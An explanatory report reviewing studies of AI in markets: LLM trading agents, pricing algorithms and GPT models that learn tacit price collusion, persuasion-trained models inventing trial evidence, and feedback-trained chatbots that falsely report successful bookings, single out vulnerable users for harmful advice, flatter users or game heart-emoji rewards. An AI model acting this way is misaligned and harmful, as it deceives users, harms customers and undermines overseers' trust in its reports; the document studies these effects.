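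*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two groups of language-model agents that traded cryptocurrency with real money over about six months. The researchers found no sign that either group could predict which way prices would move. One group lost money and made a profit on 41% of its completed trades, compared with 50% for similar retail traders. The researchers also replayed 416 real situations to several leading models and couldn't distinguish the models by the quality of their decisions.

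*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. A simulated account gained 34.5% in under six months, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But the account followed fixed fallback rules rather than the language models' advice, and it had a larger fall along the way than the fund did. The researchers' reconstructions of what the language models would have done also beat the market, but later reconstructions are weaker evidence than trades made at the time.

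Even a good return wouldn't show which skills produced it. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AStockArena*, tested 13 models live on Chinese shares and checked whether the models' trades matched their evidence and accounts. They found at least one gap at 73% of the points where a model traded, most often missing evidence.

Most of these experiments used general models not trained on trading profits. The results suggest that general ability alone doesn't give a trader an edge, perhaps because anyone can rent the same model and prices already reflect what it would find. The experiments don't rule out that a firm with private data and its own training has done better, and such a firm would have good reason to keep that secret.

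### Don't traders make markets better?

Defenders of fast trading usually argue that it makes shares cheaper to trade and prices more accurate, and there is good evidence that it does. Aldridge reviews studies in which automated trading narrowed spreads, and in which fast traders tended to push prices towards their lasting level and against temporary errors. But fast traders also amplified the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, though they didn't start it.

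The defence is stronger for automation than for the speed race. According to Aquilina and colleagues, most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, as computers replaced people on trading floors. Traders still measured their races in thousandths of a second around 2011, and in millionths only later. Investors therefore got most of the benefit before firms paid to save the last few microseconds, and the races now add to the cost of trading. Forecasters have a stronger case than racers because, as Grossman and Stiglitz argued, nobody will look for mispriced shares unless they can profit from finding them.

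### Can trading skills spread?

A trading strategy usually earns less once others copy it, so trading firms have much less reason to publish than Google had to publish the transformer. Maciejewski notes that two decades of engineering practice at Chicago's trading firms has reached outsiders only second-hand. Secrets do leak when people change jobs. In 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium, accusing two former employees of taking a valuable strategy there. The hearings revealed that the strategy involved Indian options, and the firms later settled. The alleged leak was to another trading firm, where such a secret is worth most.

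Ideas seem to enter trading more easily than they leave it. The standard design for a fast trading system, in which one continuous loop handles every task, came from web server developers. Maciejewski has released a trading system's code for anyone to use, but that code provides a quick way to process market data and contains nothing about predicting or influencing people.

Secrecy also makes the lack of public evidence less reassuring than it would be in a more open field. A trading firm could have excellent models of its opponents without outsiders knowing. Those models could hardly have influenced AI elsewhere while they stayed inside the firm, but the people who built them could take what they learned to an AI laboratory. High-Flyer staff who moved to DeepSeek had that opportunity.

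## Do pricing algorithms learn to beat rivals or to collude with them?

In simulations, pricing software often learns to avoid competing with rivals on price, even though shops buy it to outdo them. This raises both sellers' profits at their customers' expense. The best evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, suggests the same pattern, though the researchers couldn't examine the stations' software.

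Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson studied more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon and found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Many pricing programs follow a fixed rule, such as staying a few cents below the cheapest rival, but AI programs work out their own rules from experience.

### How a program learns what to charge

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated two sellers with similar products and used a separate program to set each seller's price. In each round, both programs chose a price at the same time, then saw what the other had charged. They repeated this hundreds of thousands of times. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of how customers would react.

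Each program used Q-learning, as did the simulated traders that learned to hold back. It kept a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each of 15 possible prices in each of 225 situations. A situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous round.

In the main example, the program corrected one estimate after every round, moving it 15% of the way towards the sum of the profit just made and 95% of the best estimate for the next situation. Suppose both sellers charged $1.78 last time, and a program estimates that charging $1.78 again and cutting to $1.58 are each worth $600 in present and future profit. If the program charges $1.78, earns $32 and reaches a situation worth $620, its estimate for that price rises to about $603. If it cuts to $1.58, it earns $35 but may reach a situation worth only $560, because the rival tends to respond with a cut of its own. Its estimate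 for cutting then falls to about $595. After many such corrections, the program stops cutting its price, without having been given any instructions about price wars.

The researchers measured the result with an index:

*profit index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

Competitive profit is what each seller earns when neither could gain by changing its price alone. Monopoly profit is what each would earn if one owner set both prices. Each unit costs $1 to supply. Competition would lead to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.92. With 100 potential customers, each seller would make $22.29 a round under competition and $33.75 under monopoly.

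Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of how fast the programs learned and how quickly they stopped experimenting. The index ended up between 70% and 90%. In the main example it was 85%, or about $32 a round. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the simulation in another programming language and got the same range.

### A price cut and its punishment

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding restraint and punishing cuts. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled down, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and watched what happened. The table shows a typical case, with profits calculated from the model's demand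 formula for 100 potential customers.

| Round | Price of the seller forced to cut | Rival's price | Profit of the seller forced to cut | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $1.78 | $1.78 | $32.30 | $32.30 |
| The forced cut | $1.58 | $1.78 | $35.50 | $21.40 |
| The next round | About $1.55 | About $1.55 | About $25 | About $25 |

Prices then climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut gained about $3 at first but lost more than that afterwards. Cutting the price was unprofitable in over 95% of cases.

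The rival responded about as harshly when the forced cut was only four cents, so both sellers went on to charge much less than the forced price. Programs that were merely drifting back to their usual prices wouldn't do that. The programs also charged nearly competitive prices when the researchers removed their memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible. When the programs gave little weight to future profit, the index fell as low as 16%.

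### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations must report their prices to a public database, so a program can detect a rival's price cut almost immediately. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses this data to study what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

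Stations don't announce buying such software, so the researchers inferred it from four signs: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

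Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. For example, a station might be more likely to buy software when its margin is about to rise for some other reason. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted, reasoning that brand headquarters often help pay for new technology. This method works only if adoption across the brand affects a station's margin through that station's own software and in no other way.

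Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a summary article that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. That would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 11 cents.

Margins didn't rise at local monopolies that adopted the software. If it had raised margins elsewhere by predicting demand better, monopolies should have benefited too. This suggests that margins rose elsewhere because rivals competed less. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

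A 2021 review, *Algorithmic collusion*, rated an early version of the study as only weak evidence of collusion, partly because nobody knew whether competing stations used the same program. If they did, the supplier could have coordinated prices using data from all its customers, without the programs learning anything about each other.

### Faster software can raise prices without collusion

Customers can also pay more when each seller independently maximizes its own profit. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) showed that this can happen when one seller changes its prices more often than another.

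Suppose two shops buy kettles for $30 each. At equal prices each sells 20 a day, and a shop loses one sale to the other for every dollar by which its price is higher. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges $50 and makes $400 a day. Now one shop installs software that adjusts its price to the other's within seconds, while the other still sets its price each morning. The slow shop knows the software will respond to any price cut before many customers notice, so a low price no longer gains it much. Its most profitable price is now $60, and the fast shop's is then $55. The slow shop now makes $450 a day and the fast one $625. Together they make $275 a day more than before, all of it from customers.

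Neither shop punishes the other or gives up profit today to earn more tomorrow. The fast shop even looks more competitive, because it charges less than its rival. Brown and MacKay found a similar pattern in hourly prices from five large online retailers. The retailers that changed prices more often were cheaper and appeared to use automatic rules based on rivals' prices. In a letter to Britain's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown noted that in 2021 Repricer.com charged $249 a month for software that responded to rivals within 90 seconds and $79 for software that responded hourly. Two of its customers could therefore reprice at different speeds just because they chose different subscriptions.

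Equal speed doesn't guarantee competition either. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) points out that sellers change their programs less often than the programs change prices. Each program therefore temporarily commits its seller to a pricing rule, and in the paper's model both sellers earn more than they would under ordinary competition.

In the German results, where there were two stations, margins rose only when both had the software. The difference in speed probably doesn't explain this, because it should have raised margins when only one station had the software. Punishment fits the pattern better, although the researchers may have misjudged which stations had adopted.

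### Language models as price-setters

Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu uses a language model to price goods. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested how such models behave as competitors. They used the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues but had a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 set each seller's price for 300 rounds. Each copy saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or revealing that its competitor was a machine.

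Prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the instructions had a large effect on profits. Instructions that repeated that the model shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability led to profits close to a monopolist's. With a version mentioning that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume, profits averaged $28.62 a round, or 55% on the profit index.

One possible reason is that the models sometimes wrote in their notes that they should avoid a price war, and did so more often under the first version of the instructions. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier rounds, replaced a model's notes with a warning about price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by about 4 cents on average. A note recommending undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The researchers also erased other notes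 when they made these replacements, which may account for part of either effect.

Actual retaliation was too weak to deter many rivals. When a competitor's price was $1 lower, a model's price in the next round was only about 10 cents lower under the first version of the instructions and about 2 cents lower under the second. The models seem to have kept prices high partly because they expected a price war that their rivals were unlikely to start. This fits Tran and Yu's finding that language models in a simulated financial market never punished a rival who cheated.

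In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average profit was $27.19, or 43% on the index. This more capable model still priced above the competitive level, but it stayed further from monopoly than GPT-4 had with the same instructions. In a follow-up study, they also found pricing above the competitive level, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

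Language models can also avoid competition by dividing products between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when choosing how much of each product to make.

### Would it happen outside a simulation?

Sceptics argue that Q-learning is far too slow for most shops. In a typical setting, Q-learning programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. At one price change every five minutes, that would take eight years, during which the shop would lose money on random experiments. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise well before the programs finished learning, and that a company could train its program in a simulation first.

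Training in advance gives pricing programs only limited help in colluding with new opponents. When the researchers gave each trained program a new opponent, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had found its own way of cooperating. The programs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Language models avoid this problem, since they kept prices high within 300 rounds without any training on prices.

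The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Groups of more than two or three human sellers rarely collude without talking, but the profit index for Q-learning was still 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It stayed well above the competitive level when demand varied at random or a seller kept entering and leaving the market. A harder problem is that a real shop may cut its price because its own costs have fallen. A program that punished every such cut would start many pointless price wars, and Calvano and colleagues hadn't tested whether theirs could learn to distinguish these cuts from attempts to undercut it.

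Pricing also depends heavily on the choice of algorithm. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that Q-learning programs priced far more competitively if they also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged, by working out what those prices would have earned. A sensible company might well give its program that ability. But companies tend to keep software that makes money. If two programs differ only in how readily they start price wars, the one that starts fewer may earn more and win its developer more customers, even if nobody intends to collude.

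The German study partly addresses the worry about artificial markets, because its stations sold real petrol to real drivers. Evidence from other industries is thinner. Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang reported in 2026 that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. Those companies may have been gaining market power anyway.

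### Is this an adversarial skill?

Customers lose when prices rise, and would object if they understood why, so collusion counts as a gain at someone else's expense. But the programs don't need to be able to deceive customers, or even understand them. A Q-learning program's only data are its own prices, its rival's prices and its profits. From these it learns how that particular rival responds, and it uses this to avoid a price war.

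The main evidence therefore doesn't fit the idea that conflict between AI buyers produces AI that is good at winning conflicts. It also gives little support to the idea that the skill carries over to new settings, since the programs lost most of their cooperation when they were paired with a new partner. GPT-4's restraint can't be a product of the pricing market, because it came from general training that other customers and investors had paid for.

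In one exception, Fish and colleagues had a model given the first version of the instructions compete against one given the second, and the second model charged less and earned more than the first. A company that judged its pricing software by whether it beat a rival's would choose the second model, even if two programs that didn't undercut each other would have earned more together.

In 2023, Luc Rocher, Arnaud Tournier and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye designed a pricing strategy that models a rival's algorithm to exploit it. The strategy could take much of the rival's profit, but a company that is losing heavily will eventually switch its algorithm off. The researchers found that the attacker could avoid this by steering both companies towards high prices. So even a strategy designed to exploit a rival may lead to something close to collusion.

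### Prices for individual customers

A seller that sets a different price for each customer has a much stronger reason to model people. Suppose three people would pay at most $40, $28 and $15 for a product that costs $10 to make. The best single price is $28, which two of them pay, for a profit of $36. The first buyer pays $12 less than their limit. If the seller knew everyone's limit, it could charge $40, $28 and $15 and make a profit of $53. Of the extra $17, $12 comes from the first buyer and $5 is new value, because the third person can now afford the product.

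PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* describes this extreme case, in which the market becomes more efficient but the seller captures everything buyers would otherwise have gained. Real sellers can only estimate the most each buyer would pay, and some buyers benefit. In a 2023 study, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested random prices on business customers of the recruitment website ZipRecruiter, then used machine learning to set a price for each type of customer. Personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group lost, but more than 60% would have paid less.

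There is less evidence about how often companies do this to ordinary shoppers. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that pricing consultants could use details such as a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements to set individual prices, but it didn't measure how much more people paid. Later that year, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative had volunteers check grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart at the same moment. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and some prices differed by up to 23%. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random and hadn't used personal data, and it soon ended the tests. A seller can still use random price tests to learn which kinds of shopper will accept a higher price, as ZipRecruiter did.

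Rivalry can protect customers here. Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed in 1988 that when two competing sellers can both set a different price for each customer, they may compete for every customer and charge almost everyone less than they would with a single price. That protection depends on the sellers continuing to compete, and the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment learned to stop competing.

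## What does a language model learn when it is trained to win over an audience?

A language model trained to win over an audience learns whatever that audience rewards. In experiments, models have usually learned some dishonesty or flattery along with better writing, but how dishonest or flattering they become varies greatly. In one simulated shop, training raised the share of misleading sales pitches by about half a percentage point at most. In a simulated court, a trained model invented more than six facts per trial. When the audience is real users, researchers have mostly found that models become too cheerful and agreeable.

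Meta's trial of AdLlama didn't measure whether the ads became less truthful. Most of the evidence on honesty comes from simulations in which a second language model plays the customer.

### Competing sales pitches

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 8 billion weights each. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

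GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. In the sales task, the model being trained wrote two pitches for the same product. Each simulated customer read both, wrote some thoughts and chose one. Customers had to buy something, so the contest was purely zero-sum.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the less popular pitch and trained the model to reproduce the winner. Training reduces a number called the loss, which here is the average over all products of

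*−log P(winning pitch | product)*

where *P* is the probability that the model would write that pitch for that product. The loss falls as winning pitches become more probable. The second method, text feedback, adds a term for what the customers thought:

*−log P(winning pitch | product) − λ · Σ log P(customer's thoughts | product, both pitches)*

The sum runs over the 20 customers, and El and Zou set the weight *λ* to 1. The model therefore also learns to predict why people like or dislike a pitch, which is close to opponent modelling.

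They then had each trained model compete against its original version on new products, candidates and articles. The table shows by how many percentage points the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.08 | 0.52 | 6.26 | 5.93 |
| Elections | 2.41 | 3.04 | 4.16 | 4.87 |
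| Social media | 5.44 | 7.51 | 2.82 | 2.43 |

Learning to predict the audience's thoughts helped only slightly, adding less than one point to the gain in each task, averaged over the two models.

### How much dishonesty came with the gains?

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the texts for five kinds of harm. The next table gives the percentage of texts with each kind of harm, and the relative change in brackets.

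| Harm | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
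| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell even though the posts became more popular.

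The absolute changes are less dramatic than the relative ones. A 57% rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches means about 15 in 1,024 instead of 9. This was the largest relative rise in misrepresentation, yet Qwen's pitches hardly sold better than before. El and Zou ran each check three times, and one of the three results after text feedback, 0.98%, was no higher than one from before training.

The paper's abstract also combines figures from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from Llama after text feedback. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. In that Llama run, disinformation rose more than the abstract reports, and populism rose less. The social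 media figures come from a single run.

Dishonesty probably explains little of the models' success. After text feedback, Llama wrote misleading pitches 0.32 percentage points more often. Even if misleading customers had raised each of those extra pitches' chance of winning from 50% to 100%, they would account for only 0.16 of the 5.93 points Llama gained. Unless GPT-4o failed to detect most of the misleading pitches, the customers were mainly responding to something else, such as livelier writing.

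The checks were also narrow. The disinformation check flagged a text only if it contained a number that wasn't in its source. It caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would miss an invented quotation. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back", which an honest candidate might use. El and Zou's example of misrepresentation is a trained model describing a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

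The results also depended on the audience. Some of the 20 biographies belong to film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by an average of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

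In a survey about 49 products, 38 people also preferred pitches from Llama trained with text feedback to the original model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated result. El and Zou's statistical test treats these choices as independent, although the same people made many of them, so the result is less certain than the test implies. The participants couldn't inspect the products either, so the survey doesn't show whether buyers would have been satisfied.

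### A simulated prosecutor

False claims are hard to count when a model can argue from anything it has read. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) solved this by using 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case comes with a numbered list of evidence, so any evidence a model cites that isn't on the list is invented.

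A small model played the prosecutor and had three rounds to persuade a larger model, which played the judge. After each round, the judge stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral judge started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The prosecutor's reward was

*reward = final probability − initial probability + 0.1 × format score*

The format score depends only on whether the prosecutor laid out its answer correctly. A prosecutor that moved the stubborn judge from 0.1 to 0.8 would earn 0.7 for persuasion, whether the evidence was real or invented. Apart from the small format bonus, the reward depends only on the outcome.

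Wei and colleagues trained two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, for 100 steps of reinforcement learning, then tested them on 100 new cases. The 4-billion model shifted the stubborn judge's belief by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after, which left the judge about 96% sure of guilt on average. The 8-billion model improved more, from 0.37 to 0.86.

Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained 4-billion-parameter model invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub, although all the trials date from 1913 or earlier. Its arguments also distorted real evidence more often and included instructions to the judge on what to believe, such as a statement that the probability of guilt was now over 90%.

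By the end of training, the 4-billion model invented evidence in 73% of trials against the neutral judge and in nearly all trials against the stubborn judge. The stubborn judge was told to discount weak arguments, but also that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so inventing stronger evidence was an easy way to win. A judge who could check the record, or a defence lawyer who could object, would have made inventing evidence much riskier.

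The prosecutor, by contrast, had instructions to be honest, but the reward influenced it more. In El and Zou's experiment, an instruction to stay faithful to the source similarly failed to prevent false claims.

Both trained models also made substantially more false claims in two tasks they hadn't trained on. In one, a seller tries to persuade someone to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy. The 8-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many false claims as it had before training. This is evidence that the habit transfers from one persuasion task to another, but it doesn't show that a model trained to sell would also become dishonest when it writes software.

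### Honest arguments worked too

The reward also favoured some acceptable behaviour. Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutors' arguments into 42 tactics, of which they considered 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable. They then examined 8,800 trial transcripts to see which tactics accompanied larger shifts in the judge's belief.

A simple comparison of tactics and results could mislead, because a case with a real confession is easy to win and some models argue better than others. The researchers therefore adjusted both the results and the frequency of each tactic by subtracting the average for each case and for each combination of model and instructions. They then measured the correlation between the adjusted results and the adjusted frequencies.

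Misrepresentation, false information and telling the judge what to believe had some of the strongest positive correlations with the judge changing its mind. But so did appeals to logic and anchoring (using the first piece of information as a reference point for the rest). These correlations don't prove that any tactic caused the change, but they do suggest that a model could have earned a high reward honestly. Outcome-only training didn't favor honest tactics, so it could reinforce whichever successful tactic the model found first.

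The list of unacceptable tactics has only 11 entries. The acceptable ones include appeals to fear or guilt, time pressure and exploiting people's tendency to favour what they already believe. Some of these can amount to manipulation, so a model could score low in this experiment and still persuade by unfair means.

### Was the model lying or confused?

Wei and colleagues call an invented fact deception if the model can recognise that the evidence doesn't support it but states it anyway, and hallucination if the model fails to recognise this.

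To separate the two, they collected invented claims from the beginning, middle and end of training and asked the model whether each was true. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, they replayed the trial until just before the invented claim, then had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully. They also tested the same claims on versions of the model from different stages of training.

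Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false, probably because they were bolder, but the trained versions of the model were worse than the original at recognising the same claims as false. Both versions of the test therefore suggest that training made the model's inventions more blatant and the model less able to recognise them. The model also made more mistakes when it returned to the role of prosecutor.

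Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the inventions were hallucinations. The courtroom version of the test is weaker evidence for this than the direct version, because a model trained to get convictions might keep defending its claim even when asked for the truth. A customer who relied on the claim would be misled in either case.

### Can better training prevent it?

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. The simplest was to give the model definitions of all 42 tactics and forbid the 11 unacceptable ones. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced unacceptable tactics per trial by 6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 14% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training the models first on honest trials worked better. For example, training on honest arguments written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's unacceptable tactics by 45%.

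These improvements faded once the researchers again rewarded the models only for changing the judge's mind. In one transcript, the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning listed the forbidden tactics and included a plan to avoid them, but the model then presented a letter that didn't exist.

A more effective remedy was to change the reward itself:

*reward = final probability − initial probability + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of unacceptable tactics*

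A stubborn judge's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so the penalty for three unacceptable tactics would cancel the reward for a perfect result. The table shows the changes after 200 steps of training with this penalty.

| Model | Honest examples from GPT-5.4 mini first? | Fall in unacceptable tactics | Rise in persuasion (belief shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | No | 56.7% | 27.3% |
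| 4 billion weights | Yes | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| 8 billion weights | No | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| 8 billion weights | Yes | 60.5% | 48.5% |

The penalised models became both more persuasive and more honest. Starting from honest examples improved both, and the resulting balance was similar to that of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. But the penalised models gained much less persuasiveness than those trained without a penalty. Outcome-only training had raised the 4-billion-parameter model's belief shift by about 76%, though the comparison is rough because it started from different instructions. A company that applied such a penalty would probably lose some sales, at least until customers discovered its rivals' false claims.

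The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as dictating a verdict, more than it reduced false or distorted evidence. The researchers used the same language model to spot tactics for the penalty and to measure the improvement, so a prosecutor might have learned to hide its tactics from that model. People reviewed the labels for 30 transcripts, including some from penalised models, and agreed with 95% of the labels, which makes hidden tactics less likely to explain the whole improvement.

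Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise invented claims. The models became almost perfect at this but used about as many unacceptable tactics as before, so being able to recognise invented claims was not enough to stop them from making such claims. The penalty improved the models' behaviour without making them much better at spotting inventions.

### Learning which users are vulnerable

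Persuasion in a shop or courtroom has an obvious winner and loser. Training a chatbot on its users' approval can also produce manipulation, even if the company only wants them to be happy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

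In one task, the chatbot had to book something, such as a flight, but the booking system always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to play down the risks of a harmful habit that a user was considering. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence.

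The chatbot's bad behaviour isn't surprising, because the researchers had designed these users to reward it. A more revealing test used simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to identify those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't say that the 2% were gullible. This is the clearest example of harmful opponent modelling in these experiments.

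This selective harm is hard to detect. The trained chatbots often did about as well as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy task.

Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from falsely claiming success to discouraging users from booking, for example by suggesting that the weather in New York was bad. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful.

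### From simulations to real products

These simulations show that rewarding a model for winning people over can be enough to make it less honest, even when nobody asks it to deceive. They can't show how often this happens in commercial products. Unlike El and Zou's customers and the Old Bailey judge, real customers can return a watch case, leave a bad review or sue. Competitors can also point out false claims, and companies usually combine several rewards, including some for accuracy and safety.

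The size of the models is a less obvious problem. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 14 billion weights, and Williams and colleagues in one with 27 billion. A much larger model might be better at finding honest arguments, but it might also invent evidence more plausible than a surveillance video in a pre-1914 trial.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested a larger model on real people. They trained a version of Llama with 70 billion weights to get more heart emojis from users of Meta's chatbot. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active the following week, so Meta had a commercial reason to want more hearts.

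Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, then combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million user messages. A small weight on hearts raised the rate by 9.7%, and three times that weight raised it by 28%, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%, respectively.

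The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye too soon, because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation. In the version with the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and some replies repeated the word many times. This was unlikely to keep people talking, so the model had learned to raise the measure without serving its purpose.

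Han and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot had become more deceptive, but they found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so rewarding the chatbot for hearts offered little protection against pleasant falsehoods. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, where users may be especially easy to influence.

Ordinary approval ratings have a similar weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the chatbot might have distorted a user's beliefs or made personal decisions for them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

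Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often because those users already regretted it. Approval ratings can therefore penalise harm that users notice while rewarding harm they don't. But people choose whether to rate a conversation, and the data don't show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

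Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement. This barely changed the share of answers that did so. A company can therefore avoid some of the bias in raw ratings by training on a broader standard, but this reward model didn't correct the problem.

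OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a company gives users' ratings too much weight. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

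According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it after users responded well in trials. This account is the company's diagnosis rather than a controlled experiment, but it fits the simulation results. ChatGPT carried no advertisements then, so the pressure came from a wish to please users rather than from advertisers.

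OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days, following complaints from users. The complaints worked quickly because the flattery was obvious and affected many people. Complaints would protect users much less from a chatbot that misled only the 2% of them least likely to notice.

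## Would general-purpose AI gain the same skills without this money?

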